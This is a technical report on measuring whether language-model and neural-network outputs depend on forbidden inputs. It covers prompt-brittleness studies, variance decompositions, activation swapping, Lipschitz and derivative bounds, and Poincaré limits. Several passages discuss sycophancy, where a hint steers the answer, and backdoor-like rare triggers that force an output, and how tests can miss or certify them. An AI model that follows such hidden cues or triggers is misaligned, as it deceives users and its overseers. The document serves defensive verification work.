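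In a fully crossed design, every level of each factor appears with every level of the others. Suppose a model gives answer A these probabilities under two phrasings and two orders of the options:

| | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Phrasing 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The variance of the four numbers is 0.02. The two phrasings average 0.8 and 0.6, and this difference accounts for half of the variance. Both orders average 0.7, so order has no main effect. But reversing the options lowers the probability by 0.2 under one phrasing and raises it by 0.2 under the other, and this interaction accounts for the other half. A tester who ran only the top left and bottom right prompts would see a difference of 0.2 without knowing which factor caused it.

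### Separating hard questions from fragile answers

The question itself can also be a factor. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the form of standard test questions in ways that should not change the right answer. They added typos, split and merged words, padded the prompt with spaces or quotation marks, inserted personas or emotional phrases, and paraphrased. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

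Let Y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of Y then has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | question]) + E[Var(Y | question)]

The first part is large when the model consistently gets some questions right and others wrong. The second is large when the same question goes from right to wrong as its form changes. Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as the second part divided by the total variance. Because every question appears in every form, brittleness equals the total Sobol index of the form, which includes the form's interactions with the question.

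Brittleness was roughly 50% for most open-weight models, large and small, and above about 25% for the two commercial ones. It also differed between tests. Form accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while question difficulty dominated on four other multiple-choice tests.

These shares are easy to misread because they depend on how many questions the model consistently gets wrong. Suppose a model always gets 80% of questions right and 10% wrong, and gets the last 10% right in half of their forms. Its brittleness is 20%. If a better model differs only in always getting the second group right, its brittleness is 53%, although two random forms of a question still disagree in correctness 5% of the time. Romanou and colleagues offer a similar explanation for MMLU and GPQA, where many models may have reached a similar level of competence.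 For a requirement with a fixed tolerance, the rate of disagreement is more useful.

The shares also depend on how strong the changes are. The default typo setting selects words at a high rate, each with probability 0.5. The worst of the word-level changes lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. Even so, the changes seem to have kept the questions answerable. A language model reviewed 2,400 examples of the four riskiest kinds of change and judged that only five had lost crucial information, for instance by breaking up the phrase "greater than".

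A third source of variance is randomness in the model's answers. Romanou and colleagues derive a separate term for it but ran each prompt only once, so their experiments can't separate it from the effect of form. Their prompt shares are therefore upper limits. For example, if a model answered every question correctly with probability 0.8, whatever the question's form, nearly all the variance would appear to come from the prompt. Running each prompt twice would fix this, since half the average squared difference between the two runs estimates the random part.

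### Seven factors in a political test

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) do separate this randomness in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Answers to the test's 62 propositions produce an economic and a social coordinate, each from −10 to 10. The researchers calculated the exact mean and variance of each coordinate from the model's probabilities for the four answer options, instead of sampling answers.

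The prompts varied in language (14 of them), introductory context, instruction, the symbols for the answer options, the order of options and symbols, and the wording of the persona. These features have 134,400 possible combinations. Running all of them on 62 propositions would take too much computation, so the researchers used Latin hypercube sampling, which selects a small number of combinations in which each value of a feature appears about equally often. They drew 300 combinations for each model, persona and level of numerical precision. Each language appeared about 21 times in each set of 300.

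The variance of a coordinate divides into randomness in the answers at a fixed prompt, the main effects of seven factors (the six above and numerical precision), and a residual. Debevc and colleagues report these as standard deviations in compass points rather than as percentages. The squares of these standard deviations add up to the total variance, so a factor with a standard deviation of 0.8 contributes four times as much variance as one with 0.4.

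Language was one of the most influential factors, often shifting a coordinate by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Instructions, answer symbols and option order also had noticeable effects, and precision had the smallest effect. If the requirement is that a model's political position must not depend on the user's language, these models fail it by up to about a point on a 20-point scale. By comparison, persona prompts moved Gemma 3 12B's economic coordinate from −2.7 to 6.9 when the persona favoured free markets, and to −7.4 when it was Marxist. Those shifts are legitimate because the user asked for the persona.

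The residual was lower on the economic axis than on the social one. It must come almost entirely from interactions between factors, because the researchers calculated the expected coordinate for each prompt exactly, which rules out noise in the answers. The 300 combinations are too few to identify these interactions one by one. If a forbidden input acted only through interactions, as the cue does in function C, its effect would fall entirely into the residual. Detecting it would take a total index or a design that crosses the forbidden factor with the others.

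The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, shows why low sensitivity is not enough. Its coordinates stayed near the centre, and neither the context nor the persona's wording had a significant effect. But its answers pointed in the expected political direction only 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Averaging over the orders of options and symbols places a model at the centre if it guesses at random or always picks the same position or symbol, though a model that agrees with everything can still land away from the centre. Without that averaging, a model that always picked the first option would score 4.4 towards the authoritarian end of the social axis.

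The split between randomness and prompt sensitivity also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.55 under one phrasing and 0.45 under another. If it samples from these probabilities, phrasing explains 1% of the variance in its answers. At temperature zero it always picks the more likely answer, so phrasing explains 100%. Debevc and colleagues found that in the larger models, total variability stayed roughly constant as the temperature fell, but more of it came from the prompt. A tester should therefore use the temperature that users will get.

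### What the choice of factors leaves out

A feature that never varies contributes no variance, even if it strongly affects the model's decisions. The main political experiment always required an immediate choice between four options, so a table of its seven factors would not show the effect of letting models reason and write an answer first. In a smaller comparison in English, Qwen models that did this before choosing moved 1.9 points to the left economically and 1.5 points in the libertarian direction. Both shifts are larger than the typical effect of language, though their sizes are uncertain because there were only 12 matching prompts per model.

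The choice of levels matters too, since a result for five phrasings covers only those five. Averaging over levels can also hide a large effect at one of them. If one context in ten moved a coordinate by 3 points and the other nine had no effect, the factor's standard deviation would be only 0.9.

Designs that change one thing at a time miss the effects of combined changes. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to MMLU questions, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B fell by up to about 45%, far more than with single changes. The order of the two changes also affected accuracy, so a complete design would have to include order as a factor.

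The choice of output matters just as much. Debevc and colleagues used the same models and personas to detect hate speech. Across the personas that had moved political coordinates by several points, the average probability of a "hate" label had a standard deviation of at most 0.13. A tester would have learned little from the political test about whether personas affect content moderation.

How a model combines the words of a question may also change when its answer does not. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, mask every subset of the words in a question and its options and record the model's score for the correct answer each time. For two words, the interaction is the score with both present, minus the scores with each alone, plus the score with neither. They then make a trivial change to the surrounding template,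 such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In their examples, 60–80% of the important interactions reversed sign or changed by at least a factor of two, even when the model's answer stayed the same.

This suggests that agreement between two prompts can be fragile, but it doesn't violate a requirement on the answer. Scores for half-masked questions may also be weak evidence about normal use. The method requires a lot of computation, because n words have 2ⁿ subsets.

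### Swapping the output of an internal part

Variance analysis can also treat a model's internal parts as the inputs. A transformer, the standard design for language models, is made of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier words, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the result. Each part adds a list of numbers, its activation, to a running total that later layers use.

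Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, measure how much each part matters with a method they call Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition. Their output Y is the model's score for the correct next word minus its score for a wrong one. They run the model on a prompt, replace one part's activation at the last position with the activation of the same part on another prompt, the donor, and let the later layers continue from there. They choose the donor from the ten prompts most similar in output score and in the overall contributions of each layer. The swap index has the same form as Jansen's estimator:

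swap index = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2 Var(Y))

A second index comes from setting the activation to zero instead. If subtracting it from the first index gives a positive number, the wrong content does more damage than no content, which suggests that the part carries information specific to the prompt. A negative number means the later layers depend more on the part's presence than on what it carries.

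They tried this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and therefore 24 parts, using 500 pairs of factual prompts. In one example, they replaced the first MLP's activation on "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its activation on "Cologne Carnival can be found in". The correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from first to 95th among the model's predictions. Over all pairs, the first MLP had a swap index of 0.18, the highest of the 24 parts, and a zero index of 0.08. Three standard importance scores ranked it 9th, 11th and 13th.

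Swapping may not fully explain the gap in rank. The standard zeroing score averages signed changes, so increases and decreases cancel, whereas the indices use squared changes. When Guo and colleagues replaced each activation with its average over the data set and squared the resulting changes, the first MLP again ranked highest.

If a part's effect on the output is linear, its swap index should be at most twice its zero index, because a swap involves two varying activations and zeroing involves only one. The ratio is two when the part's contribution varies around zero, and any constant contribution lowers it. The observed ratio was 2.3 in GPT-2 small and 5.4 for the first MLP of a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The second ratio is well above the linear limit, so something else, such as a non-linear response, is probably involved. Replacing the first MLP's activation in GPT-2 small with random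 noise still gave an index of 0.10, so much of the damage doesn't require meaningful content from another prompt.

Controlling what the donor shares with the original prompt gives more convincing evidence. For the first MLP, the swap index was 0.21 when both the subject and the relation (such as "is a citizen of") differed. It fell to 0.08 when the relation was the same, but only to 0.17 when the subject was the same. The attention part of the tenth layer showed the opposite pattern, with the index falling from 0.07 to 0.01 when the subject was the same. The first MLP therefore seems to carry mainly the relation, and the tenth layer's attention part mainly the subject.

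### When an index exceeds 1

A true total Sobol index can't exceed 1, because an input can't account for more than all of the variance. This limit assumes the swapped-in value is an independent draw from the usual distribution and fits with everything else in the model. Activations don't meet this condition exactly, because each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers, so a swap can create a combination that no real prompt would produce.

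If the swap always pushed the output to two standard deviations below its mean, for example, the index would be (1 + 2²)/2 = 2.5. Guo and colleagues treat any index above 1 as a sign of an invalid intervention or an unreliable estimate, and exclude that part from interpretation. The index exceeded 1 for 3 of 72 combinations of part and task, all in the first layer. In one of these, where the task was to continue a repeated sequence, swapping the first MLP moved the correct word from first place to 3,408th.

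An index below 1 doesn't prove that a swap is valid. For example, an invalid swap that always produced the same output, half a standard deviation from the mean, would have an index of 0.625.

### Tracing a forbidden input

The controlled donors could help testers find where a forbidden input travels inside a model. For sycophancy, a tester could take two prompts that ask the same question but hint at different answers, and swap the activations of one internal part at a time between them. A part with a large index might carry the hint to the answer, so developers could intervene there or monitor its activations. Guo and colleagues tested factual recall, repeated sequences and the choice between names, but not hints like these.

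Such a map would not be a certificate, because the importance of individual parts can differ from how much the whole model depends on a cue. Suppose one part adds the cue c to the output and another subtracts it. Each has a positive swap index, but the output does not depend on the cue. Conversely, suppose three parts each hold a copy of a yes-or-no cue and the model follows the majority. Swapping any one of them does not change the output, so all three indices are zero, although the cue determines the output.

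The experiments also changed activations only at the last position and scored only single-word answers, so they could miss a cue that acts through earlier positions or later in a longer response. The indices are averages over a sample, so they can miss rare triggers.

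## Bounding how fast the output can change with each input

A derivative bound covers every input in a region, including the rare ones that a sample would miss. If a tester proves that the output never changes faster than some rate M as the cue changes, moving the cue by a distance d changes the output by at most M times d. The proof requires access to the model's weights, but no sample and no input distribution.

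### From slopes to changes in output

Suppose the evidence and wording stay fixed while the cue moves from c to c′. The total change in the output is the sum of the tiny changes along the way:

f(e, c′, w) − f(e, c, w) = ∫ (∂f/∂c) dc, taken from c to c′

The derivative ∂f/∂c is the cue's column of the Jacobian. If it stays between −M and M throughout a region that contains the whole path, the integral is at most M|c′ − c| in size. So if M times the width of the cue's range is at most τ, the model meets the requirement with tolerance τ everywhere in the region. If M is zero, non-interference holds there exactly. For several forbidden inputs, the tester multiplies each input's derivative bound by the width of its range and adds the results.

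Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. A ReLU has slope 0 when z is negative, slope 1 when z is positive, and no derivative at zero. The usual remedy is Clarke's generalised derivative, which at a kink includes every slope between those on either side, so a ReLU at zero has all slopes from 0 to 1. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), a paper on estimating Lipschitz constants, uses Clarke's mean value theorem, by which the change in a function's output between two points equals the distance between them times a generalised slope at some point between them. The largest slope times the width of the input range therefore still bounds the change in output for networks with kinks.

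A derivative at a single point gives no such guarantee, because it can miss a trigger like the one in function B. It shows only that the largest slope is at least that big. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) therefore uses derivatives at a few random points as lower bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant.

The Lipschitz constant bounds how fast the output can change, but it combines the effects of all the inputs into one number. If the distance between two inputs is the largest change in any one entry, the constant is the largest value of |∂f/∂e| + |∂f/∂c| + |∂f/∂w|.

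| Function | Slope in the cue | Largest slope times width | Largest change the cue can cause | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| B | 0 or 500 | 500 | 1 | 501 |
| C | −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

For A, the Lipschitz constant only limits the cue's effect on the output to at most 1.1, which is 11 times the true figure. Most of that 1.1 comes from the evidence, which the output should depend on. Requiring a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.1 would therefore rule out every model that makes full use of the evidence. Using the cue's own slope gives exact answers for A and C. For B it gives 500, because the calculation applies the steepest slope across the whole range.

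### How the calculation works

A ReLU network alternates between two operations. It takes weighted sums of its current numbers, then applies a ReLU to each sum. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a three-layer network is a product of tables:

J = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

The W tables hold the fixed weights. Each D table holds the slopes of one layer's ReLUs, which are the only entries that depend on the input. So to bound the Jacobian over a region, the tester has to find which slopes each ReLU can have there.

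The first step is bound propagation, which carries guaranteed lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. This gives a range for the sum that enters each ReLU. If the whole range is below zero, the ReLU's slope is 0 everywhere in the region, and if the whole range is above zero, the slope is 1. If the range includes zero, the slope could be anything from 0 to 1.

Next, the tester multiplies the tables together, starting from the output. With intervals, the tester computes the upper limit using the value of each uncertain slope that makes the result largest, and the lower limit using the value that makes it smallest. This gives a guaranteed range for every entry of the Jacobian. If the range is too wide, the tester uses branch and bound, which splits the region and repeats the calculation on each piece to tighten the overall bound.

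Here is a case small enough to do by hand:

f = e + max(0, c − 1/2) − max(0, c − 1/2)

The last two terms cancel, so the cue has no effect. But the calculation treats them as two separate ReLUs. As c goes from 0 to 1, the input to each ReLU goes from −1/2 to 1/2, so each slope could be 0 or 1. The slope of f with respect to the cue is the first ReLU's slope minus the second's. This difference is 1 if the first slope is 1 and the second is 0, and −1 if the first is 0 and the second is 1. The guaranteed range is therefore −1 to 1, and the bound on the change in output is 1.

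We can now split the cue's range at 1/2. Below 1/2 both ReLUs are off, so the slope is 0 − 0 = 0. Above 1/2 both are on, so the slope is 1 − 1 = 0. The slope at 1/2 itself doesn't matter, because a single point has no width. The bound is now 0, which proves non-interference for every value of the evidence and the wording.

Splitting also tightens the bound for B. Over the full range, B's one ReLU is uncertain, so its slope in the cue lies between 0 and 500 and the bound is 500. After a split at 0.998, the slope is 0 over a width of 0.998 and 500 over a width of 0.002, so the output changes by at most 0 × 0.998 + 500 × 0.002 = 1, which is the true value.

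The tester doesn't have to know where the trigger is. They can compute from the weights that the ReLU's input changes sign at 0.998, and branching on that ReLU splits the range there. A rarer trigger would be harder to find by random sampling, but not by branching. Branching gets difficult when many ReLUs are uncertain, because n of them can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off.

Adding up over pieces fixes the bound for B, whereas a more accurate slope would not. Splittgerber computes exact Lipschitz constants for networks made of linear pieces, including some with units other than ReLU. The constant is the largest size of the Jacobian on any piece, and branch and bound finds it without visiting most of the pieces. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially. A user who stops early still gets valid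 upper and lower limits on the constant. But for B the exact constant is 501 and the exact largest slope in the cue is 500, and neither is enough to establish that the cue can change the output by at most 1.

### From RecurJac to larger networks

Fast-Lip, an early method, worked through the layers one at a time with intervals. Its bounds loosened quickly as networks got deeper, because each layer added its own worst case to the previous ones. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) reduced this problem by using the signs of slopes. Suppose the tester has already shown that the output rises with a certain neuron, though not by how much. If the neuron's weight on the cue is positive, its contribution to the cue's slope is largest when the neuron is on and smallest when it is off. The tester can fix the neuron's slope accordingly, merge its weights with those of the next layer, and repeat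 the step on the resulting shallower network. Because the tester merges the weights before accounting for the remaining uncertainty, positive and negative contributions can cancel. Where the sign is unknown, the method uses intervals instead.

Zhang and colleagues' largest network classified small images from the CIFAR data set and had ten layers, with about 7,800 hidden neurons. Computing one bound took 10.5 seconds on a single processor core, compared with 2.4 seconds for Fast-Lip, but the bounds were sometimes about a hundred times smaller than Fast-Lip's. They also use the trick that fixes B. To limit the total change within some distance of an image, they divide the distance into 30 steps, bound the slope separately for each, and add the results.

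Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, replace the remaining intervals with sloping lines. For example, let J be the slope of the output with respect to an uncertain ReLU neuron's value, known to lie between −1.5 and 1.5. The calculation needs the product of J and the ReLU's slope. Intervals allow any product from −1.5 to 1.5 whatever J is, even though the product must be 0 when J is 0. Shi and colleagues instead use the limits 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75, which are always 1.5 apart rather than 3, and prove that no other straight lines are tighter. Because these limits depend on J, later steps can use any further information about J.

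On a network with 32 neurons in each hidden layer, the true Lipschitz constant over the test region was 12.13. The new method gave 12.28, RecurJac gave 12.38, and multiplying together a separate bound for each layer gave 24.31. An exact method took 16 seconds on this network but failed to finish within 1,000 seconds when the layers had 64 neurons. On image classifiers the differences were much larger:

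| Network | Layer bounds multiplied together | RecurJac | Sloping lines | Time per image, sloping lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 3 layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional, 4 layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, convolutional, 6 layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet photographs, convolutional, 6 layers | 87 million | 714,000 | 25,100 | 137 s |

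Each figure is the average bound over small regions around 100 images. It sums the slopes for all pixels, so the bound for any one pixel would be lower. Still, a bound of a million is unlikely to certify anything useful, and nobody knows how far it exceeds the true value, because the exact methods can't handle networks of this size. Up to a minute of branch and bound reduced the first figure in the sloping-lines column from 688 to 397, but the second only from 5,473 to 5,459. Splitting seems to help most when the network is small enough for the pieces to cover a good part of the possibilities.

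*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) applies gradient bounds to control systems, such as a cart that balances a pole. A control barrier function is positive only in safe states, and its gradient must satisfy a condition ensuring that some control input can always keep the system in those states. When the function is a neural network, proving the condition requires bounding the network's value and gradient at the same time.

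Their networks use tanh, a smooth S-shaped unit, instead of ReLU, so a neuron's slope varies continuously rather than being on or off. Their method bounds each entry of the gradient above and below by linear functions of the input. It then divides the state space into simplices, the higher-dimensional equivalents of triangles, and cuts a simplex in two by splitting its longest edge whenever the bounds are inconclusive.

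For a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the proof for one system took 1.7 seconds and 1,432 regions, while dReal, an exact solver, took 635 seconds. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds, and dReal ran out of time. But the hardest system needed about three million regions and 36 minutes, even though its network also had two layers of 64. The running time depends heavily on how finely the method has to divide the input space. Halving the range of every input produces 2ᵏ pieces for k inputs, so splitting suits a controller with a few inputs much better than a classifier with thousands of pixels.

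### Proving that the output must respond

The same calculation can certify that the output depends on the evidence when a requirement says it must. If the output's slope in the evidence is at least some positive m everywhere in a region, then raising the evidence by d within that region raises the output by at least md. Functions A, B and C all pass with m = 1.

A lower bound on the slope over the whole region also exposes backdoors that an average would hide. For example, if the output is always 1 when a cue exceeds 0.998, the slope in the evidence is 0 there, so no positive lower bound m exists and the certificate correctly fails.

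Shi and colleagues tried this on a network that predicts high incomes from the Adult data set. For each of 100 people, they let one attribute vary over its full range, kept the others fixed, and bounded the slope of the network's confidence in a high income. They proved that confidence always rises with weekly working hours for 98 of the 100 people, with education for 58, and with age for 40. With RecurJac, the figures were 95, 55 and 32.

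If age is a forbidden input, the 40 proofs show a violation, because a slope that is always positive means that changing the person's age always changes the score. The same bounds can therefore certify a required input or refute non-interference, depending on whether the attribute is required or forbidden.

Each proof covers only one person, because the other attributes stay fixed. A certificate for all applicants would have to let every attribute vary at once, and the bounds would be much looser over that larger region. A failed proof is also hard to interpret. For capital gains, the method proved a rising response for only 5 people. The network may respond in both directions, or the bounds may be too loose.

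Zhang and colleagues found that such proofs are harder for deeper networks. They looked for regions in which the output's slope with respect to at least one pixel keeps the same sign, so that the output can't be flat anywhere. For a two-layer network that recognises digits, the proof covered all possible inputs. For networks of up to ten layers, the region around each image shrank steadily as they added layers.

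### Decisions, categories and words

A tester can bound the slope of the model's score. The slope of a yes-or-no decision isn't useful, because the decision jumps at its threshold and is flat everywhere else. In A, the cue moves the score by at most 0.1, so it can't change the decision for any applicant whose score is more than 0.1 from the threshold.

Regions certified this way tend to be small. For a three-layer digit classifier, Zhang and colleagues could guarantee that the answer would not change to the second most likely digit if every pixel changed by up to a certain amount, which averaged 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3, the guaranteed amount was 0.116.

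A slope bound for a categorical input is valid but can be loose, because it also covers values that never occur. If a data set records sex as 0 or 1, the network still accepts 0.5, and the bound covers the whole interval from 0 to 1. For example, the function e + 1 − |2c − 1| gives the same output at c = 0 and c = 1, but its slope in c is 2 or −2, so multiplying the largest slope by the interval's width gives a bound of 2 on a change that is actually 0. Comparing two copies of the network, one for each category, avoids the values in between.

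A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The model's output has no slope with respect to the words themselves, but a tester can bound its slope with respect to these numbers. However, a small region around one word's embedding usually contains no other word, so a certificate for that region doesn't cover replacing the word. A region large enough to include another word also includes a vast number of points that correspond to no text.

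### Why transformers are hard to bound

The attention part of a transformer makes its rate of change harder to bound. Each of its several heads compares the current token with the earlier ones by multiplying their numbers together, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average information from the tokens. The slope of a product can grow without limit. For example, the slope of x² is 2x, which grows with x. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, explains that for similar reasons self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant over any bounded region but usually none over all inputs. The known bounds grow with the length of the text and the size of the numbers.

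Recent work has made the bounds for individual attention layers more precise. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) derives a bound from the size of the weights and inputs and from the temperature that controls how sharply attention concentrates. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) accounts for how a head spreads its attention over the tokens. Its bounds were tighter than those from earlier formulas in every layer of a large image transformer with 196 tokens. Bounding the whole model still requires combining the single-layer bounds, which multiplies their looseness.

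In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the transformer design so that a bound exists for the whole model, and limited the size of the weights throughout training. With a bound below 10, a model with 145 million parameters correctly predicted 21% of next tokens in internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match 39.4%, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

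A bound that large rules out nothing, but the model's actual behaviour was far less extreme. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest number inside it was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The bound is so high because it multiplies the worst cases of all the parts, which may never occur together. The same approach worked far better on a small image classifier without attention, where it lowered the bound from 7,619 to 15.2 without reducing accuracy, which was only 45% in both cases.

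In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) measures how much looser a bound becomes when a method bounds each operation separately. One example is the variance that a transformer computes when it rescales a token's numbers. GPT-2 small uses 768 numbers per token. If the total change across them is limited, any one number could account for nearly all of it, but they can't all do so at once. A method that bounds each number separately adds up 768 worst cases, and so overestimates the nonlinear part of the change in variance by a factor of 767. The two cancelling ReLUs in the hand-worked example produce the same kind of error on a smaller scale.

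Ataei's alternative treats one attention head as a single problem and bounds how far its output can move in a chosen direction. Tests on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small let every token in a short text change by a small fraction of its size. They measured how far each bound exceeded the worst case that a search could find, as a share of the range over which the output can actually move. CROWN is a standard method of bound propagation.

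| Allowed change to each token | CROWN | Ataei |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 64% | 5% |
| 1% | 217% | 10% |

The tighter bound took about 22 seconds per head, and CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds. A change of 1% is still tiny compared with replacing one word by another. Ataei proves that an efficient algorithm can find the exact worst case for a head when the possible replacements are listed. A list of replacements fits a requirement about words much better than a region of embeddings does. But the result covers one head, and a replaced word affects all 144 heads and everything between them. If the numbers representing each token can instead vary continuously, each within its own range, finding the worst case is NP-hard with as few as two tokens.

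### An estimate from the gradient at one prompt

Because guarantees for whole language models are so loose, some researchers settle for an estimate. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compare prompts that have the same meaning but different wording. At some layer, the model represents the two prompts as lists of numbers h₀ and h₁, and the remaining layers turn these into a probability for the correct answer. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the difference in the logarithm of that probability:

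log p(h₁) − log p(h₀) ≈ ∇ log p(h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The absolute value of the right-hand side is at most the length of the gradient times the distance between h₀ and h₁. Liu and Chu call this product an upper bound, but it bounds only the approximation, not the true difference, because they drop the remaining terms of the expansion and use the gradient at only one prompt.

Function B shows how this can fail. At c = 0.5 the gradient is (1, 0, 0), which has length 1. Moving the cue from 0.5 to 1 covers a distance of 0.5, so the supposed upper bound is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, but the output changes by 1. The product can also be far too high, because the gradient's length includes slopes in directions in which the two prompts don't differ.

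Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and 500 examples from each of five data sets. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between two equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The approximation is reliable only for short distances, so it is hardest to justify in the later layers. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors and that they looked at the probability of only one token.

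The estimate seems to track real sensitivity to some extent. Within each model family, models with a higher average product also scored higher on PromptSensiScore, an existing measure based on how much a model's results vary between templates. Liu and Chu also compared kinds of edits by how far they moved the model's internal representation. In Qwen1.5 4B, typing errors moved it furthest, followed by errors in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. Changing the order of tokens in the template moved it further than replacing a token with a synonym. These comparisons can help a tester decide which edits to try first, but a low value doesn't make it safe to skip an edit.

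## From derivative bounds to limits on variance shares

If the output changes only slowly with the cue, the cue can't account for much of the output's variance. A tester who knows the slopes of the output with respect to the cue can put an upper limit on the cue's total Sobol index without estimating the index. The limit is only as reliable as the slopes, which may come from a sample or from a proof.

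### The average squared slope

The derivative-based global sensitivity measure of the cue is the average of its squared partial derivative over the input distribution:

ν = E[(∂f/∂c)²]

Squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling. In function C, the slope in the cue averages zero, but ν is 1/3. In A, ν is 0.1² = 0.01. In B, the slope is 500 with probability 0.002 and 0 otherwise, so ν is 500² × 0.002 = 500.

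*Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) describes these measures as a refinement of the Morris method, which moves one input at a time by a fixed step and averages the effects. The step is large, so the method can miss effects on a smaller scale.

The measure's main advantage is that it takes little computation. Reverse-mode differentiation, the technique that makes it practical to train neural networks, gives the slopes in every input at once, using at most about six times the computation of running the model. For a network with 10,000 inputs, finding the slopes at 1,000 points takes about as much computation as 6,000 runs, while estimating all the Sobol indices takes ten million runs. Engineers use the measure to screen out unimportant inputs. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, suggest treating an input as unimportant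 if the limit on its total index is below, say, 5%.

### From slopes to variance

The simplest version uses the maximum slope. When the evidence and wording are fixed and only the cue varies, the variance of the output is half the expected squared difference between the outputs at two independent cue values, c and c′. If the slope never exceeds M in size, those outputs differ by at most M|c − c′|. For a uniform cue, (c − c′)² averages 1/6, so the variance is at most M²/12.

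Using the average squared slope takes one more idea. For a uniform cue, we can write the output g(c) as a constant plus a sum of waves:

g(c) = a₀ + a₁ cos(πc) + a₂ cos(2πc) + a₃ cos(3πc) + …

The waves are uncorrelated and each has variance 1/2, so

Var(g(c)) = (a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …)/2

Differentiating a wave multiplies its height by π, 2π, 3π and so on. The average squared slope is therefore

E[g′(c)²] = π²(a₁² + 4a₂² + 9a₃² + …)/2

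Every term here is at least π² times the matching term in the variance. This proves the Poincaré inequality for the uniform distribution:

Var(g(c)) ≤ E[g′(c)²]/π²

The inequality holds for each fixed combination of evidence and wording, so it also holds on average over all of them. The average of the left side is E[Var(f | e, w)], the numerator of the cue's total index, and the average of the right side is ν/π². Dividing by the output variance gives

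T ≤ ν / (π² Var(f))

For another input distribution, a different number K, the Poincaré constant, replaces 1/π²:

T ≤ K ν / Var(f)

K is the largest possible ratio of a function's variance to its average squared slope under the input's distribution. For the uniform distribution on [0, 1], K is 1/π², or about 0.101, and the half-wave cos(πc) reaches it. For the standard normal distribution, K is 1, and straight lines reach it. Doubling the spread of an input multiplies K by four, because a function with the same slopes then changes by twice as much and has four times the variance.

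Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended the result from uniform and normal inputs to a broad class of continuous distributions. But some distributions have no finite K. Roustant and colleagues give the example of an input that is uniform on two separate intervals, 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. A function can equal 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, rising only in the gap, where there are no data, so its average squared slope is zero even though its variance is not. An attribute recorded as 0 or 1 creates the same problem, since the function's slopes at 0 and 1 may not reflect the difference between its values there.

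This problem does not arise if the maximum slope also holds across the gap. The argument with two cue values then works for any distribution, and the constant is the input's variance. This variance is 1/12 for the uniform distribution, 1 for the standard normal, and 1/4 for an attribute that is 0 or 1 equally often.

Converting every input to a uniform one, so that the same constant applies to all of them, can make the limit useless. Roustant and colleagues consider the sum of two independent standard normal inputs. Applied directly, the inequality gives each input a limit of 1/2, which is exactly its index. After conversion to uniform inputs, the indices are the same, but the slopes near the ends of the range become so steep that ν, and therefore the limit, is infinite.

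### Limits for the three functions

| Function | True total index of the cue | Limit from average squared slope | Limit from maximum slope, with 1/π² | Limit from maximum slope, with 1/12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0099 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.0099 |
| B | 0.0079 | 600 | 300,000 | 250,000 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The limits for A are close to the true values. For C, the average squared slope works well, but the maximum slope gives a looser limit because it treats every value of the wording as if it had the steepest slope, which occurs only at 0 and 1. For B, all the limits are correct but uninformative because they are at least 1, and an index can't exceed 1.

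A tester would usually estimate ν from slopes at random points. If none of those points hits B's trigger, the calculated upper limit is zero, which is false. A maximum slope obtained by bound propagation can't fail in this way.

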